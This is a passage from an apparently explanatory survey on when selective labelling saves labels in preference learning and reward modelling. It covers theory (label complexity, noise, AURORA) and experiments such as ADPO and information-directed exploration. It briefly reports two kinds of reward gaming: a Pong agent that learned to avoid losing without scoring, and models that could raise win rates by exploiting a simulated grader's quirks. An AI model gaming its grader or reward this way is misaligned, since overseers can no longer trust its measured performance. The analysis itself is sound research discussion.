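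An operator can use a probe only with access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually don't provide. Training the probe also requires labelled errors. Wang had thousands of questions with known answers, but an operator would have to collect labels from the stream, and uncertainty sampling would supply few confident errors. Using part of the label budget on randomly chosen interactions would supply some. Probes trained on FinQA did much worse on a second set of financial questions, and probes trained on the second set did much worse on FinQA. In these tests, the probes usually did worse than the output-based rules. A probe may therefore fail on new kinds of input, where the operator most needs it.

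## How many labels can selection save in principle?

A selection method that saves half the labels in one experiment may save none in the next. Theorists therefore study label complexity, the number of labels any method would need to bring the error down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This number depends on what they assume about the inputs, the rule to be learned and the noise. Selection can reduce it exponentially under some assumptions and not at all under others.

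### The best case

Learning a single cutoff is the easiest case. Suppose again that a support chatbot should pass refund claims above some unknown amount to a person, that every label is correct, and that the operator will accept an error of ε = 0.001. Labeling claims at random leaves a gap between the largest claim known to be safe for the chatbot and the smallest known to need a person. After n labels, this gap contains about 2/n of all claims, so the number of labels needed grows as 1/ε. In this example, the operator needs on the order of 1,000 labels.

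With 1,000 stored claims sorted by amount, the program can label the middle one, discard the half whose labels that answer settles, and repeat. This takes about log₂ 1,000, or 10, labels. Reaching an error of one in a million takes about 20 labels this way, compared with about a million without selection.

A program on a stream can't pick the middle claim and has to wait for a useful one. The rule of Cohn and colleagues queries only when consistent hypotheses disagree, and Banerjee, Halpern and Peters count its queries in *Always Asking for Labels is Optimal (in a well-studied setting)*. The claim in round t falls in the gap only if it is one of the two claims closest to the cutoff so far, one on each side. Each of the t claims is equally likely to have arrived last, so the chance is at most 2/t. Over T rounds, the expected number of queries is between ln T and 2 ln T + 1. For 100,000 claims,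 that is about 12 to 24 labels. If a person takes over every claim in the gap, the program also makes no mistakes.

Selection reduces only the number of labels. To reach an error of 0.001, the program must still examine up to 2,000 claims, although it needs no more than about 16 labels. By then, only about one claim in 1,000 is useful. More complicated rules need longer streams. The lecture slides *selective sampling (realizable)* put the number of unlabelled cases needed to reach error ε at about (d/ε) log(1/ε). Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible combination, which is 1 for a cutoff. With d = 100 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 690,000 interactions, or about a week of a stream with 100,000 a day.

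An operator can also wait longer and need fewer labels. *Selective Sampling for Online Best-arm Identification* (2021) proves this for a program that has to find the best of several options from noisy measurements. The program must see a minimum number of cases, however many it labels. Beyond that minimum, waiting for more cases lets it label more selectively, and the paper's algorithm stays close to the best possible tradeoff between waiting time and number of labels.

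### When selection saves nothing

The disagreement coefficient measures how much of this saving carries over to other problems. Take all the rules that differ from the best one on at most a share r of inputs, and find the share of inputs on which any of them disagree. The coefficient is

θ = the largest value of (share of inputs in disagreement) / r, over all r > ε.

For the cutoff, the rules within r of the best one have cutoffs up to r to either side, so they disagree on a fraction 2r of the claims and θ is 2. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) explains that a problem is easy when good classifiers disagree on only a small fraction of the examples, because the program can then concentrate on those examples. With correct labels, the expected number of queries over n interactions is at most of order θ d log² n.

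Now suppose the chatbot handles every claim correctly except those in one narrow band of amounts, which may be anywhere or may not exist. If the band would contain 0.2% of claims, it has 500 possible positions that don't overlap. Each possible band differs from "no band" on only 0.2% of claims, but together the bands cover every claim, so θ is 500. Finding that a claim was handled correctly rules out only the bands containing that claim. Even a program that can choose any amount may therefore need about 500 labels to find the band, and random labelling needs 500 on average. Once one failure has been found, binary search locates the two ends of the band with a few labels each. Most of the labels go to finding the first example of a rare failure, which is often what the operator wants labels for.

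The number of labels saved depends on the inputs as well as the rule. Banerjee and colleagues show that if inputs are spread evenly in all directions and a flat boundary through the centre separates the classes, the disagreement rule needs on the order of d^(3/2) log T labels, where d is now the number of features. They then place two-feature inputs along the two branches of the curve y = 1/x, with one class on each branch, and allow any straight line as a boundary. For any point, some line separates it from the rest of its branch and puts it on the same side as the other branch. That line labels every other point correctly but this one incorrectly, so the other labels cannot determine this point's label. The disagreement rule therefore queries every input, even though a modest number of random labels would be enough to learn an accurate boundary.

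### What noise does to the saving

Labels contain mistakes, and even the best rule available to the model may get some correctly labeled examples wrong. The goal is therefore an error rate of at most ν + ε, where ν is the best rule's error rate.

*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) restates an argument by Kääriäinen that selection can't always save labels. Suppose every interaction is identical and graders prefer response A either 51% or 49% of the time. Telling these two cases apart with 95% reliability takes about 6,800 labels, and the number grows as 1/ε², where ε is the distance from 50%. Selection can't reduce this number because no interaction is more informative than another.

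In general, under worst-case noise, selection needs at least about ν²/ε² labels, while random labelling needs about ν/ε², ignoring constants and the complexity of the rules. Selection can therefore reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most about 1/ν. With ε = 0.001 and ν = 0.01, selection needs about 100 labels and random labelling about 10,000. If graders contradict even the best rule on a quarter of comparisons (ν = 0.25), which is possible with subjective preferences, the numbers are 62,500 and 250,000.

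The ratio reflects how many interactions a program has to label as the stream continues. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) notes that in the worst case the number of labels must grow in proportion to ν times the number of interactions. With ν at 10% and 100,000 interactions a day, the program would need on the order of 10,000 labels a day, ten times the budget in the running example.

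Until recently, it wasn't clear that every class of rules could achieve even this saving. Earlier general guarantees multiplied the number of queries by the disagreement coefficient θ or a similar quantity. With ν = 0.1 and θ = 10, the factors ν and θ cancelled, and the guarantee showed no improvement over random choice. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes the θ factor from the leading term, which dominates when ε is small compared with ν. Selection then needs fewer labels than random choice for every class of rules, by a factor proportional to ν. The disagreement coefficient can still affect the smaller terms.

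These results allow any kind of noise. Selection may save many more labels if a given input always gets the same label and errors arise only because no available rule fits all the labels. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) lists this case as a direction for future work.

### Milder noise

Larger savings return if graders are almost evenly split on only a few interactions. The strictest version of this assumption is Massart noise, where the probability of the more likely label is at least 1/2 + τ for every input. If at least 70% of graders agree on each comparison, then τ = 0.2, and about 30 labels on the same comparison identify the majority view with 99% reliability, however small ε is. A binary search that collects 30 labels at each step still needs a number of labels that grows with log(1/ε).

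The two condolence messages break this assumption, because graders split evenly between them. The Tsybakov noise condition allows such cases if they are rare. It requires the share of inputs whose label probability lies within t of 50% to be at most c × t^α, for some constants c and α, so a higher α means fewer near-ties. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) finds how many queries a program needs if it must keep its extra mistakes, compared with the best rule, bounded however long the stream runs. In terms of this α, the number grows as T^(2/(2 + α)) over T interactions, so the saving is substantial but no longer exponential. For 100,000 interactions, that is about 2,200 queries at α = 1 and 320 at α = 2, before accounting for constants, logarithms and the VC dimension.

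Selection can also help with Bradley–Terry reward models, since these are a form of logistic regression. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that selection can exponentially reduce the number of labels needed for logistic regression in some problems. The algorithm in that analysis has access to all the possible inputs and can request labels for any of them repeatedly. An operator can do this with stored comparisons but not with a stream.

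### Permission to abstain

Zhu and Nowak avoid assumptions about noise by letting the classifier decline to answer. Each abstention counts as 1/2 − γ of a mistake, where γ is small. At γ = 0.01, it counts as 0.49 of a mistake, barely less than the 0.5 expected from a random guess.

Their program keeps every prediction function whose squared error on the labels so far is close to the lowest. For a new comparison, these functions give a range of plausible probabilities that A beats B. The program abstains if the whole range lies within γ of 50%. Otherwise, it predicts the likelier winner if the range lies entirely on one side of 50%, and queries the label if the range includes 50%. With γ = 0.05, this gives the following decisions.

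| Plausible chance that A wins | Decision |
|---|---|
| 46–53% | Abstain without a label |
| 60–90% | Predict A without a label |
| 20–90% | Query |

The condolence messages could be in the first row and the drug question in the last. A program that requests a label whenever it can't determine which side of 50% a case is on would keep requesting labels for the condolence messages. Zhu and Nowak prove that for any large enough budget of B labels, there is a problem where every such program ends with an excess error of at least order 1/B, while their program reaches an error as small as ε.

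The number of labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε), multiplied by the complexity of the functions and by 1/γ². The factor 1/γ² is 400 at γ = 0.05 and 10,000 at γ = 0.01, so a strict limit on abstention removes much of the saving unless ε is very small. The guarantee compares the program with the best classifier that never abstains. The number of labels would grow as 1/ε² again if the comparison were with the best classifier that can abstain, because the program would have to find the exact edge of the abstention zone.

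Whether abstention helps an operator depends on what happens to the cases where the model abstains. A reward model can treat two condolence messages as equally good, with no further work. If a person has to take over, the ambiguous cases no longer use up the label budget but still take that person's time. Abstention also makes some guarantees possible when an adversary injects inputs into the stream. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) analyses this setting.

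### Mistakes against queries

Label complexity describes the final model, but a deployed system also makes mistakes while it is learning. The refund cutoff shows the tradeoff between the number of labels and the number of mistakes. Suppose the chatbot responds to each claim before any query, using a cutoff in the middle of the gap, and the program stops querying at some point. The table gives approximate averages for 100,000 claims, assuming amounts are spread evenly and half of all claims should go to a person.

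| Program stops querying after | Labels | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 claims | 9 | 500 |
| 1,000 claims | 14 | 50 |
| 10,000 claims | 18 | 9 |
| Never | 23 | 5 |

The last five labels prevent about four mistakes, while the five labels requested between the 100th and 1,000th claims prevent about 450. Even the program that never stops querying makes some mistakes, because it responds before it receives the label.

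Hanneke and Yang study the best possible version of this tradeoff in *Toward a General Theory of Online Selective Sampling*. They analyse how both totals grow with the length of the stream, for any class of rules with a finite VC dimension and for examples built to produce particular curves. They note that much less is known about this problem than about pool-based selection. So an operator can't look up the curve for a given task, but can still decide how to weigh mistakes against labels. Querying without end is the best row in the table if one mistake is as bad as ten labels, while stopping after 1,000 claims is best if one label is as bad as 20 mistakes.

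### When the stream drifts

All the results so far for programs that wait for useful cases assume that interactions come from one fixed distribution. *Active Learning with a Drifting Distribution* (Yang, 2011) lets the distribution change in every round while the correct rule stays the same. For example, a shop might get more large claims in December without changing its refund policy.

Mistakes can stay frequent even when the input distribution changes slowly, because the stream could gradually concentrate on inputs the program is still uncertain about. The number of mistakes would then grow in proportion to the stream's length. Yang excludes this by requiring the distributions to come from a family in which, for any chosen precision, a finite number of distributions approximate all the others. The program eventually collects enough experience with distributions close to each of them. If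 the labels are correct, the share of interactions that lead to mistakes then falls towards zero. The share that needs labels also falls towards zero if the disagreement coefficient grows more slowly than 1/ε.

How quickly this happens depends on how varied the family is. If the number of representatives grows as ε^(−m), the number of mistakes grows at most as T^(m/(m+1)), ignoring logarithms and the VC dimension. The limit on queries is the same, multiplied by the disagreement coefficient. For 100,000 interactions, T^(m/(m+1)) is about 320 at m = 1 but 32,000 at m = 9. In Yang's example of a family with smoothly varying densities, m equals the number of input features. A typical embedding has hundreds of features, so the guaranteed saving would be almost zero.

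Unlike Yang, *Selective Sampling with Drift* (2014) covers changes in the correct rule, such as a shorter refund period. It studies linear classifiers and compares the program's mistakes, including those on unlabelled inputs, with the losses of a sequence of classifiers that can change over time.

### AURORA: selection for preference comparisons

The result closest to preference learning is for AURORA, Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm for deciding when to ask an expert for a comparison. It works with preference functions f(x, a, b), which score from −1 to 1 how much better response a is than response b to prompt x. If f is a difference between two rewards, the expert's verdicts can follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

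Each round runs as follows.

1. A prompt arrives. The program already has a current best estimate of f from an online regression method, which updates after each label.
2. The program keeps every preference function that is still plausible. A function stays if the squared differences between its values and the program's estimates at the time, added up over all past queries, are at most a limit β. The limit is high enough that the true function almost certainly stays.
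3. For each plausible function, the program finds the response that the function ranks first. These responses are the candidates.
4. If there is only one candidate, the program uses it and makes no query.
5. If there are several, the program finds the largest disagreement between any two plausible functions about any two candidates. This width is an upper estimate of what a wrong choice could cost. The program keeps a running total of the widths in queried rounds.
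6. While the total is below about √T, the program draws two candidates at random with equal chances. After that, it favours candidates with high estimated rewards. A candidate whose reward is lower than the best by some gap has a chance of 1/(A + g × gap), where A is the number of possible responses and g controls how strongly the program favours the best one.
7. The expert compares the two responses, and the regression method updates its estimate.

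Suppose there are three possible replies to the veterinary drug question and two plausible reward functions. The first gives A, B and C rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. The candidates are A and B, because neither function ranks C first. A's advantage over B is 0.4 under the first function and −0.2 under the second, so the width is 0.6 and the program makes a query. If later labels rule out the second function, only A remains and the queries stop. They would also stop if both functions ranked A first but disagreed about the size of its lead. An ensemble score based on variance could still trigger a query then, although the label wouldn't change which reply the user gets.

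#### The guarantee

As before, regret adds up the shortfall of both responses. Up to constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the number of responses, Sekhari and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ min{√T, d/Δ} and queries ≤ min{T, d²/Δ²}.

Δ is the smallest advantage of the best response over any other, across all prompts. The eluder dimension, d, measures how long new cases can remain hard to predict from earlier ones. It is the length of the longest sequence in which, at every step, two functions can nearly agree on all the earlier cases and still differ noticeably on the next. For linear functions, d is roughly the number of features.

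The limit holds because the width is at least Δ whenever more than one candidate remains, and the eluder dimension restricts how many times plausible functions can differ by that much before the labels rule some of them out. The limit applies whatever order the prompts arrive in, and the program doesn't need Δ as an input.

The table uses d = 10 and a stream of 100,000 prompts.

| Δ | Chance that the best response wins | d²/Δ² | Limit on queries | Limit on regret |
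|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 316 |

Reducing the gap to a tenth multiplies d²/Δ² by 100, which raises the limit on queries to the whole stream. Even with the larger gap, the limit is ten times a 1% label budget before including the omitted factors, one of which is A³ (64 with four possible responses).

A single near-tied prompt makes Δ tiny, so Sekhari and colleagues also prove a version that counts near-ties. If T_ε prompts have a gap of at most ε, the limit on queries is roughly T_ε² + d²/ε², up to the same kinds of factors as before and never more than T. Suppose ε is 0.1. If 100 of the 100,000 prompts are near-ties, the limit is about 20,000. If 1,000 are, T_ε² alone is a million, which is more than the number of prompts, so the result no longer guarantees any saving. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via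 Online Regression* (2023) gives a query limit that also depends on the eluder dimension and the number of near-ties, but for experts who give the right answer directly.

A better algorithm couldn't avoid this problem entirely. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose regret never exceeds order √(AT) must query on the order of T times for some problem with a gap of √(A/T). With two responses and 100,000 prompts, that gap is 0.0045. But an operator may not need regret that low. Always using the worse response would lower reward by 0.0045 per prompt, which users would hardly notice. A program could avoid requesting these labels by treating small gaps as ties, as Zhu and Nowak's classifier does.

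For agents that act over several steps, Sekhari and colleagues run a separate copy of AURORA for each step, which multiplies the bounds on regret and queries by the number of steps. The agent can outperform the expert it learns from because it chooses the action that the expert's comparisons favour, which may not be the one the expert would have taken.

### Assumptions that fail for large neural networks

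AURORA's guarantee holds only if the model can represent the true preference function. It also requires that preferences not be circular, as the Bradley–Terry formula does. A larger network can represent more functions, which makes it more likely to include the true one but also increases the eluder dimension. In the extreme case, a network could fit any verdict on a new prompt regardless of what it had learned from earlier ones. Every prompt would then count as new, and the limit on queries would equal the length of the stream.

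Training only a small linear head on a fixed backbone keeps the dimension d manageable, but the limit of d²/Δ² queries is still too high to be useful. If the backbone outputs 4,000 numbers, d is about 4,000, and with Δ = 0.1 the limit is 1.6 billion queries. A stream of 100,000 prompts a day would take 44 years to supply that many. The limit also assumes that the true preferences are a linear function of the backbone's output, which nobody can check in advance.

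Computation is another obstacle. AURORA has to find every response that some plausible function ranks first, and nobody can search all the plausible settings of a network with billions of weights. An ensemble can stand in for the full set, but its members may all rank the same response first when other plausible functions wouldn't, and AURORA would then skip a query that the proof requires. The proof also requires a regression method whose total loss stays close to that of the best function in the class, on any sequence of prompts. Ordinary training of a large network doesn't guarantee this. Sekhari and colleagues leave practical implementations to future work.

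Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, proves nearly optimal label complexity for selection with neural networks under Tsybakov noise, and exponential savings when the network can abstain. These results describe how the number of labels grows as the target error shrinks, for networks and training procedures that meet the proofs' assumptions. They don't give the number of labels that a pretrained language model would need to learn a new task. That number could be far below the limits calculated here, since the model starts with much of the knowledge that a learner in the theory still has to acquire.

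## How many labels has selection saved in preference learning?

Reported label savings in preference learning range from none to a projected factor of 1,000. Much of the spread comes from researchers using the term "active learning" for different problems. A team collecting preference comparisons can make three choices.

- Whether to label: an interaction arrives, and the program decides whether a label on it is worth the cost. This is the stream decision.
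- Which prompt to label: the team has a stored collection of prompts, and the program picks the ones to send to graders.
- Which two responses to compare: the prompt is already settled, the model writes several responses, and the program picks the two that the grader will see.

The labels saved by choosing which response pairs to label may not carry over to choosing which deployment interactions to label. Even if 1,000 well-chosen pairs taught a reward model as much as 10,000 random pairs, an operator with 100,000 interactions a day would still have to decide which 1,000 of them to label.

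A formula in the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, helps explain why the choice of responses can matter so much. The formula, which is similar to expected gradient length, puts the information in a comparison at roughly p(1 − p) × ‖x‖², where p is the chance that response A wins and x is the difference between the two responses' representations. Two paraphrases might have p = 0.5 and ‖x‖ = 0.2, which gives 0.01. Two very different answers might have p = 0.8 and ‖x‖ = 2, which gives 0.64, 64 times as much. A program that avoids comparing paraphrases can therefore save many labels even if it labels every prompt, but this doesn't help an operator whose system has written only one response.

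Liu and colleagues also discuss choosing the grader, since the same comparison is more informative when a reliable person judges it. The experiments below do not cover that choice.

### Video clips of games and robots

The modern work starts with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the score. Instead, people watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. A reward model was trained on these judgments, and the agent learned to get high rewards from it.

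To choose which clips people would compare, the program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had three reward models predict the winner of each, and showed people the pairs whose predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues wanted to choose pairs by the expected value of the information in each label, and they call this method a crude approximation to that. When they chose pairs at random instead, using 700 labels per robot task and 5,500 per game, they found that selection had made performance worse in some tasks.

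The paper's best-known number is that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The fraction is this small because a reward model, once trained, can score every interaction by itself, not because of how the pairs were selected. An agent that learned from random pairs would also need labels on only a small fraction of its interactions.

The timing of the labels also mattered. When all the labels came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the task, because the agent later reached situations that the labels didn't cover. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which made the rallies very long.

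Disagreement remained a common way to choose clips. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) adopted it because it had reliably produced the best agents in an earlier comparison of sampling methods. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) describes a version closer to stream-based selection. The program scores an ensemble's disagreement about a pair of clips from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (evenly split) and requests a label only if the score passes a threshold. It continues until it has collected a fixed number of labels, so the threshold affects which pairs are labeled but not how many.

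### Two responses out of a hundred

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) extended the question to language models by testing ways to choose which two responses to compare. Their program drew prompts at random from a public collection and requested a label for every one. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate responses, and the program picked two.

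The researchers compared four ways of picking.

- Passive choice takes two responses as the language model happens to write them.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair on which an ensemble of ten small heads disagrees most, measured by variance.
- Double Thompson sampling picks one ensemble member at random and takes its favourite response, then does the same with another random member. If both choose the same response, it tries again, up to 30 times.

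Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed roughly 3,000 labels to match what passive choice achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept refining its estimates for responses already known to be poor. Double Thompson sampling compares only responses that some ensemble member ranks first, much as AURORA does. Unlike AURORA, it requests a label even when every member has the same favourite.

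The test also suited this method. The language model never changed. The researchers had the reward model choose the best of 100 new responses to each test prompt and measured how often that response beat an ordinary one. A reward model can do well on this test without ranking bad responses accurately.

A tenfold saving also depends on where along the learning curve it is measured. All the curves in this experiment levelled off. As passive choice nears its ceiling, each further improvement takes many more labels, and the ratio of labels needed by the two methods rises. No number of passive labels would raise performance above that ceiling.

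A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro, rather than people, chose the winners, with random noise from the Bradley–Terry formula. On average, it would give the same verdict twice on the same comparison only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. The saving therefore doesn't rely on clean labels, but the noise follows exactly the formula that the learning model assumes.

### Asking only about uncertain comparisons

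Ji, He and Gu (2024) study the stream decision itself in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*. They begin with a theoretical algorithm that improves on AURORA's limit on queries by removing the factor A³, where A is the number of possible responses. But the algorithm assumes that rewards are a linear function of known features, and the operator has to know the smallest reward gap Δ in advance.

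Their practical method, ADPO, is much simpler, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover it. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model's own probabilities supply the reward:

r = β × log(probability of the response now / probability before preference training),

where β is a constant. ADPO goes through the comparisons in batches.

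1. It computes the difference between the rewards of the two responses.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, it requests a label.
3. If the difference is above the threshold, it uses the model's own guess as the label.
4. The model trains on both kinds of label, and the program moves on to the next batch.

The paper's formula reverses the inequality in steps 2 and 3, but its explanation and label counts match the version given here. With the main threshold of 1.5, the program requests a label unless the model gives one response at least an 82% chance of winning. Every reward is zero at the start of training, so the program requests a label for every comparison at first and begins to skip some only as the model becomes more confident.

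#### Where the saving came from

The experiment used Zephyr, a language model with seven billion parameters, and about 62,000 prompts, each with two responses. The score is the average over six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped partway | 35,700 | 58.60 |
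| DPO on everything | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without its own guesses, threshold 0.8 | 38,000 | 58.46 |
| ADPO without its own guesses, threshold 1.2 | 43,000 | 58.50 |

ADPO used 48% fewer labels than full DPO and scored slightly higher. But full DPO's last 26,000 labels added only 0.06 points, so an operator could have saved 42% of the labels just by stopping early.

The last two rows are the clearest test of selection. Here the program requested labels for the uncertain comparisons and dropped the rest. The resulting model scored slightly lower than ordinary DPO did with 35,700 unselected labels. On this evidence, choosing the uncertain comparisons saved no labels by itself, and ADPO's advantage came from training on the model's own guesses.

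Training on those guesses also reduced the number of labels ADPO requested, from 40,000 to 16,000 at a threshold of 1.0. A likely explanation is that training on a guess makes the model more confident in similar guesses, so fewer comparisons fall below the threshold. Some of the savings may therefore come more from the model's growing confidence than from growing accuracy.

The individual tests support this concern. ADPO scored 3.6 points higher than full DPO on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but about 0.3 points lower on the other five tests taken together. As Ji and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1.8 to 1.0, the number of labels fell from 43,000 to 16,000. The TruthfulQA score rose from 43.2 to 48.4, while the score on school maths problems fell from 29.3 to 20.4, below the 27.9 measured before preference training. If ADPO were simply picking the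 most useful labels, using fewer of them shouldn't raise one score and lower another by so much. None of the six tests measures whether people prefer the model's replies, which was the purpose of the labels.

Even if selection accounted for the whole saving, ADPO achieved it at a very high query rate, labelling about half of the comparisons. An operator who can label only 1% would need a far lower threshold, and the average score had already dropped to 58.12 at 16,000 labels.

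### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

Asghari and colleagues, whose 100-head ensemble was described earlier, measured the largest saving in labels for a language model. Their experiment, published in March 2026, tested a method for choosing which two responses to compare, combined with a faster way of training on the results.

The experiment started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained to follow instructions but not on preferences. It used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, maths and science, with another 1,000 kept for the final evaluation. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the human graders. The measure of success was the win rate, the average chance that this simulated grader would prefer the trained model's response to the original model's.

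#### Four ways to train

All four methods learn from comparisons in batches of 64.

- Offline training collects every label on responses from the original model, fits a reward model to them and then trains the language model against it.
- Periodic training collects 25,600 labels, produces an improved language model, uses it to write the next set of responses, and repeats.
- Online training updates both the reward model and the language model after every batch. For each prompt, the current language model writes sixteen responses, and the grader compares two of them chosen at random.
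- Information-directed exploration, the full method, trains online in the same way but sends the grader the pair with the highest variance across the ensemble.

Models trained online were known to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response. The signal is ordinarily the predicted chance that the response beats its rival, minus one half, so a response with a 60% chance gets 0.1 and one with a 40% chance gets −0.1. A constant of 0.02, for example, would change these to 0.12 and −0.08. Lowering the learning rate also delayed the collapse, but the resulting model was worse.

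#### Dividing the gain

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Selection accounts for only part of this saving. The offline model learned from labels on the original model's responses, while the full method collected labels on the latest model's responses. Learning from labels on an earlier model's behavior is the problem that Christiano and colleagues saw in Pong, and solving it doesn't require selection.

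Comparing plain online training with the other two methods helps separate the effects of each change. It differs from offline training in when the updates happen and in their details, including the added constant. It differs from the full method mainly in choosing the pair at random. The full method also has a larger reward head, but Asghari and colleagues found that a larger head didn't help the other methods. The gap between the online and full-method curves is therefore a fair measure of the benefit of selecting pairs rather than choosing them at random.

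The online curve lies between the other two. The Salt's summary of the results, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, notes that online and periodic training both helped but didn't close the gap to the full method. So online updating and the choice of pairs both contributed. Asghari and colleagues plot the curves but don't state how many labels online training needed to reach the same win rate. If it needed 50,000, for example, online updating would have cut the labels by a factor of 4 and the choice of pairs by a further factor of 2.5.

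Results for periodic training at 20,000 labels don't help answer this question, because periodic training is the same as offline training until its first update, which comes after 25,600 labels.

#### How far the result carries over

Asghari and colleagues labelled every prompt and left the choice of prompts to future work. An operator who can label only 1% of interactions would therefore need another method to choose which ones to label.

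The same simulated grader supplied the training labels and judged the final win rate, so a model could raise its win rate by learning to exploit the grader's quirks. Real people may also be less consistent than the simulated grader. Christiano and colleagues found that on the robot tasks, human labels were typically between half as efficient and just as efficient as labels computed from the true score. This doesn't directly lower the tenfold figure, because noisier labels would slow offline training too, but a simulation can't show whether the ratio would stay the same.

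Saving labels this way takes more computing time. For each label, the language model writes sixteen responses to the labelled prompt and sixteen to an unlabelled prompt used for extra training. That makes 32 responses per label, compared with about four in offline training. The extra computing is worthwhile when an expert has to judge each comparison, but less so when another model can do it cheaply.

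It is also unclear why infomax, the rule the full method uses to pick pairs, did so well here after falling behind in the experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues. This may be because the candidates now come from a language model that keeps improving. If the model rarely writes poor responses any more, infomax can't waste many labels on them.

#### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline training. They fit each curve with the formula

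win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants fitted to each method. A larger b means that the win rate approaches 100% faster.

Under this formula, the ratio of the labels the two methods need grows as n to the power (b_full / b_offline) − 1. For the ratio to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the full method as for offline training. If b were only 1.5 times as large, the ratio at a million labels would be about 70. Small errors in the fitted curves can therefore change the projection by a factor of more than ten.

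A billion labels is also 5,000 times the largest number in the experiment, which measured only the tenfold saving. The formula assumes that offline training would keep improving up to a billion labels, but Asghari and colleagues cite research in which current methods gained little from much more preference data. If offline training levels off, it may never match the full method, and no ratio could be calculated.

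### Choosing prompts from a stored collection

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, each prompt comes with two fixed responses, and the program chooses which prompt to label next. Zhao and Jun argue that most earlier methods use only the amount of uncertainty in the estimated reward gap between the responses, but that predicting the winner depends on whether the range of plausible gaps includes zero.

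Suppose the reward model gives the following estimates for three stored comparisons.

| Estimated reward gap | Plausible range | Shrinkage needed to exclude zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 ± 1.0 | 0.5 to 2.5 | None |
| 0.2 ± 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 ± 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 |

A rule that picks the widest range would label the first comparison, although its winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling would label the third because its estimated gap is smallest. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule scores each comparison by the half-width of its range minus the size of its estimated gap. It labels the second, whose range has to shrink most before the winner is clear.

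They prove that this can save many labels in a simple case with d unrelated comparisons. The true reward gap is 1 in all but one of them, where it is a small number ε. A rule based on width alone spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels to get every winner right. The greedy rule stops labelling the easy comparisons early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the width rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

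Half of those 200 labels go to a single near-tie, which graders would decide 52.5% to 47.5%. The saving is real if the goal is to predict every winner correctly, but an operator who treats near-ties as equal has no reason to collect those 100 labels.

#### Results on real preferences

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained a small reward head on a frozen Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters, requested labels in batches of 50 and repeated the experiment 50 times. The reward head predicted held-out preferences more accurately when the greedy rule chose the labels than when any of five alternatives did, including random choice. With a rule that ignores the labels received so far, accuracy was high early but then stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun plot the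 accuracy but don't state how many labels the greedy rule saves.

Each reward head also picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the picks. The greedy rule beat every alternative at three label budgets, although some differences were within the margin of error.

One of the alternatives was a stream-based rule, which went through the comparisons in shuffled order and labelled the first one whose plausible range extended below 0.1. In the best-of-eight test, the greedy rule's advantage was largest over this rule, which implies that the stream-based rule did worse than even random labelling. It did so despite having information that no operator would have. The researchers had put the preferred response first in every pair, so a confidently wrong prediction also fell below 0.1 and qualified for a label. Part of the weakness may come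 from taking the first comparison that passes a threshold when better ones come later, which a program working on a stream often can't avoid.

The experiment with synthetic data shows how a poor choice of score can waste labels. It had 60 easy comparisons and 40 hard ones, and the hard ones all depended on the same feature. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the hard ones and learned little about the other features. It could confidently determine the winner in a far smaller share of comparisons than any other method, including random choice.

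### Ranking a fixed set of items

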